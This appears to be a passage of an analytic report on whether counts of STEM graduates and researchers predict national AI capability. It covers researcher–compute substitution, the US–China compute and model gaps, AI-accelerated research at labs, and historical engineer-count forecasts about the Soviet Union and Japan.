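| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the right-hand column but less so of the middle one. There, using a different calculation for the price of compute moved the estimate below 1, making people and compute weak complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, which is too large to show whether people and compute are complements or substitutes.

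The weakest part of the data is research compute, which labs do not publish. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year. An error in the ratio would affect the slope only if the true ratio varied. This would affect the second estimate most, because a fixed ratio means that every lab could run the same number of frontier experiments in 2014 as in 2024. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". It explains 98 percent of the variation, but this fit is partly automatic because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

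Later evidence casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the ratio of research to training compute is one to three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, although the two sources may separate research from training differently.

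The staff and wage data have problems too, since the headcounts include product and operations staff and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The method also assumes that labs can choose the cheapest mix of people and chips. A lab that wants to triple its research staff in a year may not find enough good people, and would then spend the money on chips. That would look like substitution in the data even if the lab would have preferred researchers.

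Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and do not offer a better estimate. They suggest that labs randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, then measure the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A lab's spending gives a rougher estimate of the value of an extra researcher. If a lab minimises its costs, the percentage gain in research from 1 percent more of an input equals that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. So 10 percent more researchers would give about 3 percent more research. Doubling the researchers without adding compute would give about 26 percent more if σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is 1, and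 less if σ is lower.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Research output is not yet progress. Whitfill and Wu connect the two with a second equation, in which *F* is the research output from the formula above:

yearly improvement in algorithms = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

*A* is the current quality of the algorithms and θ (theta) is a scaling constant. λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. φ (phi) measures whether past discoveries make the next proportional improvement easier (above 1) or harder (below 1).

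Bloom and colleagues (2020), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found φ well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The growth rate produced by a given amount of research kept falling, so those industries needed ever more research to grow at a steady pace. AI seems to follow the same pattern, but much faster. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, meaning a given capability needs a third as much training compute. Research effort, counting both people and compute, also triples, so progress per unit of effort falls by about two-thirds a year.

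If ideas get harder to find, a country with a constant lead in research effort eventually stops pulling further ahead, because it finds the easy ideas sooner and then has to work on harder ones. On Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, a country that always has four times the research effort of another ends up with algorithms four times as efficient. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, that is a lead of about 15 months.

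The same conversion works for countries A and B. If their inputs all grew at the same rate for long enough, B would end up about 3 months ahead of A in algorithms if the elasticity is 2, about 5 months behind if it is 1, and about 18 months behind if it is 0.5. B would also have less compute for training, so its models would be weaker than these gaps imply. But labs read each other's papers and copy each other's methods, which shortens any lead in algorithms.

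### The compute gap between the United States and China

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap has been widening. The United States received 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026). China had about 18 percent of the chips but about 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker.

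Counting by owner gives China a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate would raise China's share to about 8 percent.

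The smuggling estimates rely partly on mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines and components needed to make them. Without the most advanced chip-printing machines, China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, can pack only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million, many of them with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million for Nvidia's. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's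 output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

Export controls probably explain only part of the gap. China's share of compute has fallen since the controls began, and a pause in official Nvidia sales in 2025 left Huawei as the country's main supplier. But American companies invested far more in AI over the same years, and would have bought most of the world's chips even without the controls.

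The future gap in computing power between the United States and China depends heavily on policy. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to that available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 to one in 2027 and falls to between 3 to one and 5 to one by 2030. If it enforces the controls strictly, the ratio reaches 12 to one in 2027, then rises to 17 to one by 2030 if China struggles to make more chips or falls to 5 to one if it succeeds.

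Engineers could help to close that gap, so a country's technical workforce may affect its AI capability through compute as well as research. China has many engineers working on memory and chip design, but their work takes years to produce results. Huawei's main long-term remedy for its weaker chips, stacking layers of circuits on top of each other, will not reach its AI chips until 2030.

The table applies the formula to these numbers, with the American values set to 1, China's compute at 10/72 (about 0.14) and equal weights on people and compute. Its three rows use the talent counts from earlier sections.

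| Measure of China's talent lead | Chinese research output, σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite conference authors, 1.2 to one | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Active AI researchers, 3.6 to one | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| STEM graduates, 4.4 to one | 1.53 | 0.78 | 0.27 |

China comes out ahead only when the elasticity of substitution between people and compute (σ) is high and the count of talent is broad. If only elite authors are counted, China stays behind even when people and compute are perfect substitutes, with an output of 0.67. When σ is 0.5, the choice of count makes little difference.

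Equal weights also favour China. They imply that American labs spend half their research budget on people, slightly above the top of the Council of Economic Advisers' range for labour costs. If people have a weight of one-third, China's output based on the count of active researchers is 0.78 even when σ is 2.

National totals are only a rough measure of research compute. Much of a country's compute goes to serving customers or running other software, and Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. A government or company that concentrated its chips on research could do better than the table implies. The formula also treats all of a country's researchers as if they shared one pool of chips, but they work for dozens of competing organisations.

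### When AI does some of the research

Headcount was a fair measure of research labour when people did all the research, but AI agents now do part of it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and examining data on computing power, staffing and model performance. Its main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

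METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, AI alone raised the pace of progress about 1.8-fold. Assuming that researchers and computing power have equal weights, that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and that progress is proportional to research output, Anthropic would have needed about 3.2 times as many researchers (1.8²) to match that pace without AI.

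A separate calculation gives a similar number. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* converts this into a 2.83-fold rise in what a researcher achieves, which is less than eightfold because researchers also do work other than coding. The result hardly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work.

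Estimates of the acceleration are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

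AI also helps with some research tasks much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues cite recent test reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. In these tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but the models had low success rates on complex debugging. The tests differ from the real problems of training a language model, and there is little public evidence on how well agents handle those problems on their own.

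The evidence on whether AI can come up with good research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with human ones. They also cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra, which found that AI systems had weaknesses in choosing ideas and carrying them out.

AI agents could make headcounts either much less useful or, for a small group of people, more useful.

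**Compute stands in for people.** Whitfill and Wu write research labour as human researchers plus the copies of an AI system that can do the same job:

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K*ᵢ/*c*

*K*ᵢ is the compute available for running AI researchers, *c* is the compute each copy needs, and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers. Suppose China has 3.6 human researchers for every American one but 0.14 times the compute, and both countries use the same share of their compute to run equally efficient AI researchers. American research labour overtakes China's once American AI does about three times as much research as American human researchers. If China has only 1.2 human researchers for every American one, American AI has to do less than a quarter as much research as American human researchers.

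AI systems that do research use the same chips as experiments, so a country must divide its compute between them. A country with more chips has an advantage whatever the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. If σ is below 1, the number of experiments limits progress, and the country can run more of them. If σ is above 1, it can run more AI researchers.

**Expert judgement becomes more valuable.** AI may instead take over most, but not all, research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, with a share that only humans can do, which shrinks as AI becomes more capable. If AI did 80 percent of a researcher's work almost instantly, the researcher could spend all day on the other 20 percent and complete five times as many projects. Each additional person able to do that 20 percent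 would then be worth five times as much as before, given enough compute for the extra projects. Someone whose skills lay entirely in the automated 80 percent would add little.

If AI takes over routine research work, people may still be needed to decide which problems to work on and whether surprising results are real. Forecasters should then give more weight to counts of elite researchers and less to counts of graduates. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model architectures, where checking takes many.

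Their calibration suggests that people still matter a great deal in 2026. For AI to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point gain on a standard index of model capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and think this figure is rising.

If compute is replacing people, labs should spend a growing share of their research budgets on running AI, and if judgement is the bottleneck, they should pay more for the few people who have it. Both seem to be happening. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and high pay at Anthropic suggests that some people's skills are still scarce.

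## Talent and AI results across countries

If talent counts predict AI capability, countries with more graduates or researchers should build more of the leading models and use AI more widely. The table below compares talent counts with these two outcomes for ten large countries.

The graduate totals come from CSET, which published them for the eleven countries that trained the most in 2020. South Korea, Britain and Canada are not among the eleven, so they trained fewer than Japan, which had the smallest total on the list. The researcher ranking uses the share of NeurIPS 2025 authors who work in each country. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, China has 41 percent and the United States 34 percent. All other countries share the remaining 25 percent, so none of them can rank above third. The model counts come from Stanford HAI, which used Epoch AI's database. The figures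 for AI use come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which estimated the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025.

| Country | Population, 2020 (millions) | STEM graduates, 2020 | Rank in elite researchers, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Working-age people using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,411 | 3,570,000 | 1 | 30 | 16% |
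| India | 1,396 | 2,550,000 | 3 or lower | not charted | 16% |
| United States | 331 | 820,000 | 2 | 50 | 28% |
| Russia | 145 | 520,000 | 3 or lower | not charted | 8% |
| France | 68 | 220,000 | 3 or lower | 1 | 44% |
| Germany | 83 | 216,000 | 3 or lower | 0 | 29% |
| Japan | 126 | 192,000 | 3 or lower | not charted | 19% |
| South Korea | 52 | under 192,000 | 3 or lower | 5 | 31% |
| Britain | 67 | under 192,000 | 3 or lower | 1 | 39% |
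| Canada | 38 | under 192,000 | 3 or lower | 1 | 35% |

Stanford HAI's chart of models shows only selected places, so a country missing from it may still have produced some. Germany's zero is more reliable, because Stanford HAI credits Europe with two models in 2025, and France and Britain account for both. The charted counts, including one for Hong Kong, add up to 89, but the database has 95 models for the year. Stanford HAI counts a model once for each country with an author on it, so the 89 may include some models more than once, and at least six models must come from other places or have no recorded country.

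### Rank correlations

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tied countries share the average of their ranks. If the countries missing from the chart made no notable models, the correlation between graduates and notable models across the ten countries is 0.08, which is almost no relation.

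The correlation would rise from 0.08 to 0.52 if India had made four of the six unplaced models and Russia the other two. With only ten countries, though, chance could plausibly explain any correlation below about 0.65. Adding the other four countries on CSET's list (Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and Iran), with no models each, lowers the original correlation to −0.03.

A country's graduate total mainly reflects its population, since the two have a correlation of about 0.9. Population is no better than graduate totals at ranking countries by models, with a correlation of roughly zero.

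The number of elite researchers is a better predictor, with a correlation with models of 0.71 if the eight countries below the top two are treated as tied. But that correlation depends almost entirely on China and the United States, which the researcher count ranks in the wrong order. Ranking the other eight in their true order could raise or lower it a great deal.

AI use has a correlation of about −0.7 with total graduates, so people in countries with more graduates tend to be less likely to use AI. Part of the reason is that this compares a total with a rate. China's 16 percent rate of AI use is roughly 155 million people, while the American rate of 28 percent is about 60 million. Across the seven countries with published graduate totals, AI use has almost no correlation (0.04) with graduates per head, which should be a better guide to the spread of AI than the total. Russia has the most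 graduates per head of the seven and the lowest AI use.

National income seems to matter more than talent, since the countries with the highest AI use are all rich. Microsoft's estimates start from data that its own products collect, so they are probably less reliable in China, where people mostly use Chinese AI services. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, so the estimates are also a poor guide to AI use in factories.

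### India and Russia

India trains three times as many STEM graduates as the United States, and the Council of Economic Advisers found that it also awards more bachelor's degrees in science and engineering. Yet Carnegie's rankings of the leading institutions for elite researchers included no Indian institution in 2022 or 2025, and India's share of these researchers fell by 2 percentage points between those years.

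India and Russia both appear in Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which uses Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²³ calculations. Training a model at that scale costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. Russia's Yandex, for example, released a language model with 100 billion parameters in 2022. Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland also appear, but Indonesia, Iran and Mexico do not, although those three together train about 730,000 STEM graduates a year, more than France, Germany and Japan combined.

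Weak graduates don't obviously explain the gap between India and China, which made 30 notable models in 2025 while India made at most a handful. Loyalka's team found that final-year computer science students in China, India and Russia had similar scores. If those students were about equally good, the gap must have other causes. Graduate totals don't show that China has far more computing power and investment, or that most of its elite researchers now stay. They also don't show that sanctions have restricted Russia's access to advanced chips since 2022, or that many of its programmers have emigrated.

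### What a count of notable models measures

Counts of notable models are also a flawed measure of national AI capability. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* classes a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, is highly cited, has more than a million monthly users, is historically important or cost more than a million dollars to develop. The last criterion favours rich countries whatever their talent, because spending can make a model notable.

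The counts also change after publication. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 40 notable AI models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from France for 2024, figures that Bett (2025) reproduced in *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024*. The 2026 edition lists 50 American models for 2025 and describes this as a fall from the year before, so Epoch AI must have added more than ten American models to the 2024 count since the 2025 edition. Anyone who compared the 40 with the 50 would wrongly conclude that American output had grown by a quarter.

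Britain's rank depends on how models are attributed to countries. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and Britain, because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. Google made 12 notable models in 2025, but Stanford HAI credits Britain with only one. Crediting Britain with most of Google's models would put it third in the world but would barely change the correlation with graduates, which would fall to 0.05.

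The count also gives every notable model equal weight. South Korea ranks third in the table with five models, but none of them was at the frontier.

### Indices that already contain talent

Several organisations publish overall rankings of countries in AI, including Stanford HAI's Global Vibrancy Tool and the Global AI Index from the British media company Tortoise. These two include talent in their scores, so talent will correlate with the total even if it has no effect on anything else they measure.

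Suppose an index gives talent a weight *w* and everything else a weight of 1 − *w*, and that the two parts are unrelated and vary equally. The correlation between talent and the index is then:

correlation = *w* / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

With a weight of 0.2, the correlation is 0.24, even though talent predicts nothing in this example. Real indices will show much higher correlations because big, rich countries do well on most components.

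The Council of Economic Advisers found that China awarded nearly twice as many science and engineering doctorates as the United States, while the United States produced 90 percent more top AI researchers with doctorates. It also pointed out that most notable models were American and suggested that this might show a more talented American workforce. That may be right, but workforce quality cannot be used to explain or predict a country's models if it is judged by those same models.

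### The gap between the best American and Chinese models

Comparing countries over time avoids some of these problems, because population and national habits change slowly. China passed the United States in STEM doctorates in 2007, and its lead has grown since. If the doctorate count predicts frontier capability, the gap between the two countries' best models should have closed after some delay.

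According to Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been developed in the United States. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap probably refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

At the end of 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the index and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, as Epoch AI calculates, which makes the gap worth about seven and a half months:

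(154.0 − 145.3) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7.5

The scores are uncertain by several points, and each point is worth almost a month.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, using a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

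CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the frontier, at about the level of GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to lead, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points on both private tests, which developers could not easily have trained on. On one of these, a software test, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78, while on a public set of mathematics problems it scored 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 100.

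The estimates since then have varied widely:

| Date | Chinese model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months behind (CAISI) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with an American model 6 months older (CAISI) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 17 of 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, against 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI and CAISI) |
| October 2026 | Several | About 3 percent behind (Bloomberg Intelligence) |
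| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 points, against 65 for the best American model (Artificial Analysis) |

The June result comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A month later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. Those models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

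China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports the 3 percent figure, along with gaps of 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. A percentage gap can look small because the test is easy. DeepSeek V4 was 3 percent behind on the mathematics problems above, but 42 percent behind on a private test of abstract reasoning (46 against 79).

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, made its tests harder in late October and added more private ones. 祁 (2026) notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world under the old tests and twelfth under the new ones. Most of the apparent change between October and December therefore came from the new tests. In November, Ahmed (2026) estimated in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

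Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI have stayed between about four and nine months since 2024, with no clear trend. China's lead in doctorates and its share of elite researchers both rose a great deal over the same period. If talent alone determined the gap, it should have narrowed steadily. America's growing lead in computing power may have cancelled out the effect of China's growing talent, but two countries over four years provide too little data to separate these effects. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

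Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, also makes the gap harder to interpret. 祁 reports Anthropic's finding that groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies have not publicly confirmed the details. If distillation contributed much, the gap reflects how quickly Chinese developers can learn from American models and understates how far behind they would be on their own.

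### What lag would make the doctorate count right

China overtook the United States in STEM doctorates in 2007, but the best AI models were still American in December 2026. If a lead in doctorates eventually produces a lead in models, the lag is more than 19 years.

Such a long lag is less strange than it sounds, because the count of new doctorates is a flow and research depends on the stock. On the main definition used by Zwetsloot and colleagues, China awarded about 15,700 more STEM doctorates than the United States in 2019 and would award about 37,200 more in 2025. If the lead grew evenly from zero in 2007, and evenly again after 2019, China trained about 250,000 more people than the United States over those 18 years:

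(0 + 15,700) ÷ 2 × 12 + (15,700 + 37,200) ÷ 2 × 6 ≈ 253,000

The United States had a larger stock of doctorate holders because it had awarded more doctorates in earlier decades. If it had awarded 12,000 more a year than China for the 25 years before 2007, or 300,000 in all, China's stock would catch up in about 2027, twenty years after its yearly count did. Emigration would delay this further, since a large majority of Chinese doctorate holders in the United States have stayed there.

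The doctorate count did better at predicting research. China overtook the United States in elite conference authors between 2022 and 2025, 15 to 18 years after overtaking it in doctorates in 2007. This fits the idea that the number of trained people is eventually reflected in published work. But nobody predicted that lag in 2007, and a lag chosen afterwards is weak evidence. A forecaster who had assumed a ten-year lag would have expected China to lead by 2017, but in 2019, 59 percent of elite authors still worked in the United States and 11 percent in China.

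### The record of talent-based forecasts

Three well-known forecasts from 2018 to 2021 relied partly on Chinese talent. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. Discovery needs a few brilliant researchers, but implementation needs many competent engineers, and China had those. He divided AI into four areas and estimated how the balance of capability between the two countries would change in five years:

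| Area | China–US balance in 2018 | Expected in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet services | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business software | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Perception, such as face recognition | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous machines, such as driverless cars | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Some of this turned out reasonably well. By 2023 Baidu and Waymo were both running driverless taxis, and Chinese companies were among the world leaders in face recognition. But the most important AI products of 2023 were general-purpose language models, which were outside his four areas, and China was about a year behind in them. Lee had allowed for this possibility, writing that another breakthrough as big as deep learning, made inside one company, could bring back an age of discovery and favour the United States. His forecast about engineers therefore depended on a quiet period in research, which ended sooner than he expected.

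Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020) that China was on course to overtake the United States in AI within the decade. Part of their evidence was that China trained about four times as many STEM graduates and three times as many computer scientists. Their deadline is around 2030, so it is too early to call them wrong. China has already overtaken the United States in elite conference authors, but not in frontier models.

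The US National Security Commission on AI reported in 2021 that China had "the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" within a decade if trends did not change. Schmidt chaired the commission, so the two forecasts are not independent. The commission's forecast is also hard to score because it depends on trends not changing. The commission recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the United States restricted exports of both chips and equipment from October 2022. If China still trails in 2031, the commission could argue that its warning changed the outcome.

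None of the three forecasts included a probability, and "overtake" could refer to research, products or military uses. A simpler forecast, that the country with the best models would keep the lead, would have been right every year since 2018. CSET suggested that growth in STEM graduates might position Brazil and Mexico for future success, but this has not happened in AI so far. Between 2015 and 2020, the number of graduates rose by about 26 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Mexico, while Japan's stayed roughly constant. Yet Japan, but not Mexico, appears in Our World in Data's list of countries with large models.

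### Engineers, skills and economic growth

Economists can compare many more countries when they study growth than when they study AI. In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that talented people raise growth when they start or improve businesses and lower it when they enter occupations that mostly redistribute wealth. They tested this by comparing countries' growth in income per person between 1970 and 1985 with the shares of students in engineering and law at the start of that period. Engineering stood for productive careers and law for redistributive ones.

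Economies grew about 0.5 percentage points a year faster in countries where the share of students in engineering was 10 percentage points higher, and about 0.3 points slower where the share in law was 10 points higher. This is the best support in the growth literature for paying attention to what students study. But the finding is about shares, not totals, so it isn't evidence that China's size gives it an advantage. It is also unclear whether the mix of students caused the differences in growth. Students may choose engineering because they expect industry to grow, and a government that promotes industry may expand engineering courses at the same time.

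Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared how well years of schooling and pupils' learning explained economic growth in about 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. They measured learning by combining international mathematics and science tests into one score for each country. Years of schooling and initial income together explained about a quarter of the differences in growth. Adding test scores raised this to about three-quarters, and years of schooling then had no significant effect. A country whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points faster each year.

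A gap of 2 points a year would make one of two equally rich countries 2.2 times as rich as the other after 40 years. Hanushek and Woessmann therefore tried to rule out other explanations. In one test, they compared immigrants in the United States who went to school in their home countries with immigrants from the same countries who went to American schools. The home country's test scores helped to explain the earnings of the first group but not the second, which suggests that the scores reflect schools and not just culture. Critics reply that the growth result depends heavily on East Asia, where test scores and growth were both high.

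Hanushek and Woessmann also looked separately at the shares of pupils with basic skills and of top performers. A share of pupils with basic skills ten percentage points higher was associated with about 0.3 points more growth a year, and a share of top performers ten points higher with about 1.3 points more. Few countries could raise their share of top performers by that much, since it averaged only about 5 percent. But the result suggests that forecasters using education data should prefer test scores to enrolments, and look at the top of the distribution as well as the average.

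## Engineer counts and past technology races

Most forecasts that link China's graduates to leadership in AI are too recent to judge. But officials and journalists have compared countries' engineer counts since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to check the older forecasts based on those comparisons.

### Soviet engineers and Sputnik

In 1955 the US National Science Foundation published a study of Soviet education by Nicholas DeWitt of Harvard's Russian Research Center. According to Time magazine, he drew on Soviet statistics and publications and on the accounts of refugees and foreign observers. The Harvard Crimson (1960) reported that in a second study he put the Soviet Union "way above" the United States in training engineers. A later Crimson story, *De Witt Discusses Russian Lead in Science Students*, gives his ratio as two to three Soviet graduates in scientific and technical professions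 for every American one.

American officials saw these numbers as a measure of which country was ahead. The CIA's *Scientific Manpower Resources of the USSR* (1956), the text of a talk, compares American companies' scramble for engineers with a race between the United States and the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that they were losing that race. Congress responded in September 1958 with the National Defense Education Act, which provided about a billion dollars over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

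That same month, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (1958) questioned the shortage, pointing out that the country was in a recession, some engineers had lost their jobs and demand for new engineering graduates had fallen.

DeWitt seems to have been right about the direction of Soviet numbers. A National Academies committee found in the 1960s that the Soviet Union had as many scientists and engineers as the United States, and that each had about a quarter of the world's total. Producing more graduates each year would eventually close a gap in the totals.

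The forecast that Soviet technology would overtake American technology was much less accurate. The Soviet Union put the first person into space in 1961, but Americans landed on the Moon in 1969. The Soviet Union fell so far behind in computing that in the late 1960s its government chose to copy IBM's System/360, an American design already several years old, for its main family of computers.

The early Soviet lead in space had more to do with one well-funded programme than with the number of engineers. Soviet designers had built their first long-range missile to carry a very heavy nuclear warhead, so it had plenty of power to launch a satellite. The state could give rocketry the best people and materials, but it could not do the same for all the industries that computing depends on, from components to software.

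Contemporaries saw why the totals might mislead. Shimkin (1955), in *Russia's Engineers*, argued that Soviet technical education was designed to "mass-produce supervision of manufacturing routine". He thought this could work only as long as the country could borrow innovations from the West, as it had before the war, when Western firms designed and built many Soviet factories. His view is close to the modern argument that having many engineers helps a country use technology more than invent it.

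The CIA's *Capabilities and Trends of Soviet Science and Technology* also warned that comparisons of degree holders left out the many Americans in technical jobs who had no degree, and that the Soviet Union probably spent only about half as many hours on research as the United States. If that was still true when the two countries had equal numbers of scientists and engineers, the average Soviet scientist or engineer spent about half as many hours on research as the average American one, a difference that graduate counts don't show.

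### Japan and the move to software

In the 1980s the favourite comparison was engineers per head. American commentators often pointed out that Japan trained about as many engineers as the United States with half the population. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that the American policy establishment feared Japan would become the leading economic power through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors.

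The forecast looked right for a while. Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips in the early 1980s and dominated the world market by the end of the decade. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry also started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason by logical inference, using many processors at once. Americans saw it as a bid to lead in AI, and the US government and American companies responded with their own programmes. The project ended in 1992 with working prototypes but little commercial effect, partly because ordinary computers had improved so quickly that specialised machines were no longer worth building.

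Japan's larger loss was in the rest of the information technology (IT) industry. *Going Soft*, by Arora, Branstetter and Drev, followed 133 American and 77 Japanese IT companies from 1983 to 2004. Between 1983 and 1988 the Japanese companies produced 70 percent more US patents than the American companies for the same research spending. Between 2000 and 2004 they produced 20 percent fewer.

Arora and colleagues trace the reversal to software. They used patent citations to measure how much hardware inventions relied on software. After adjusting for the growing number of software patents available to cite, they found that an IT patent from 2003 was about 3.2 times as likely to cite a software patent as one from 1990. Japanese companies lost ground in semiconductors and computer hardware, where inventions relied most on software, but caught up in consumer electronics, where inventions relied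 on it least. The end of Japan's economic bubble and the strong yen cannot easily explain this pattern, since both affected all three sectors.

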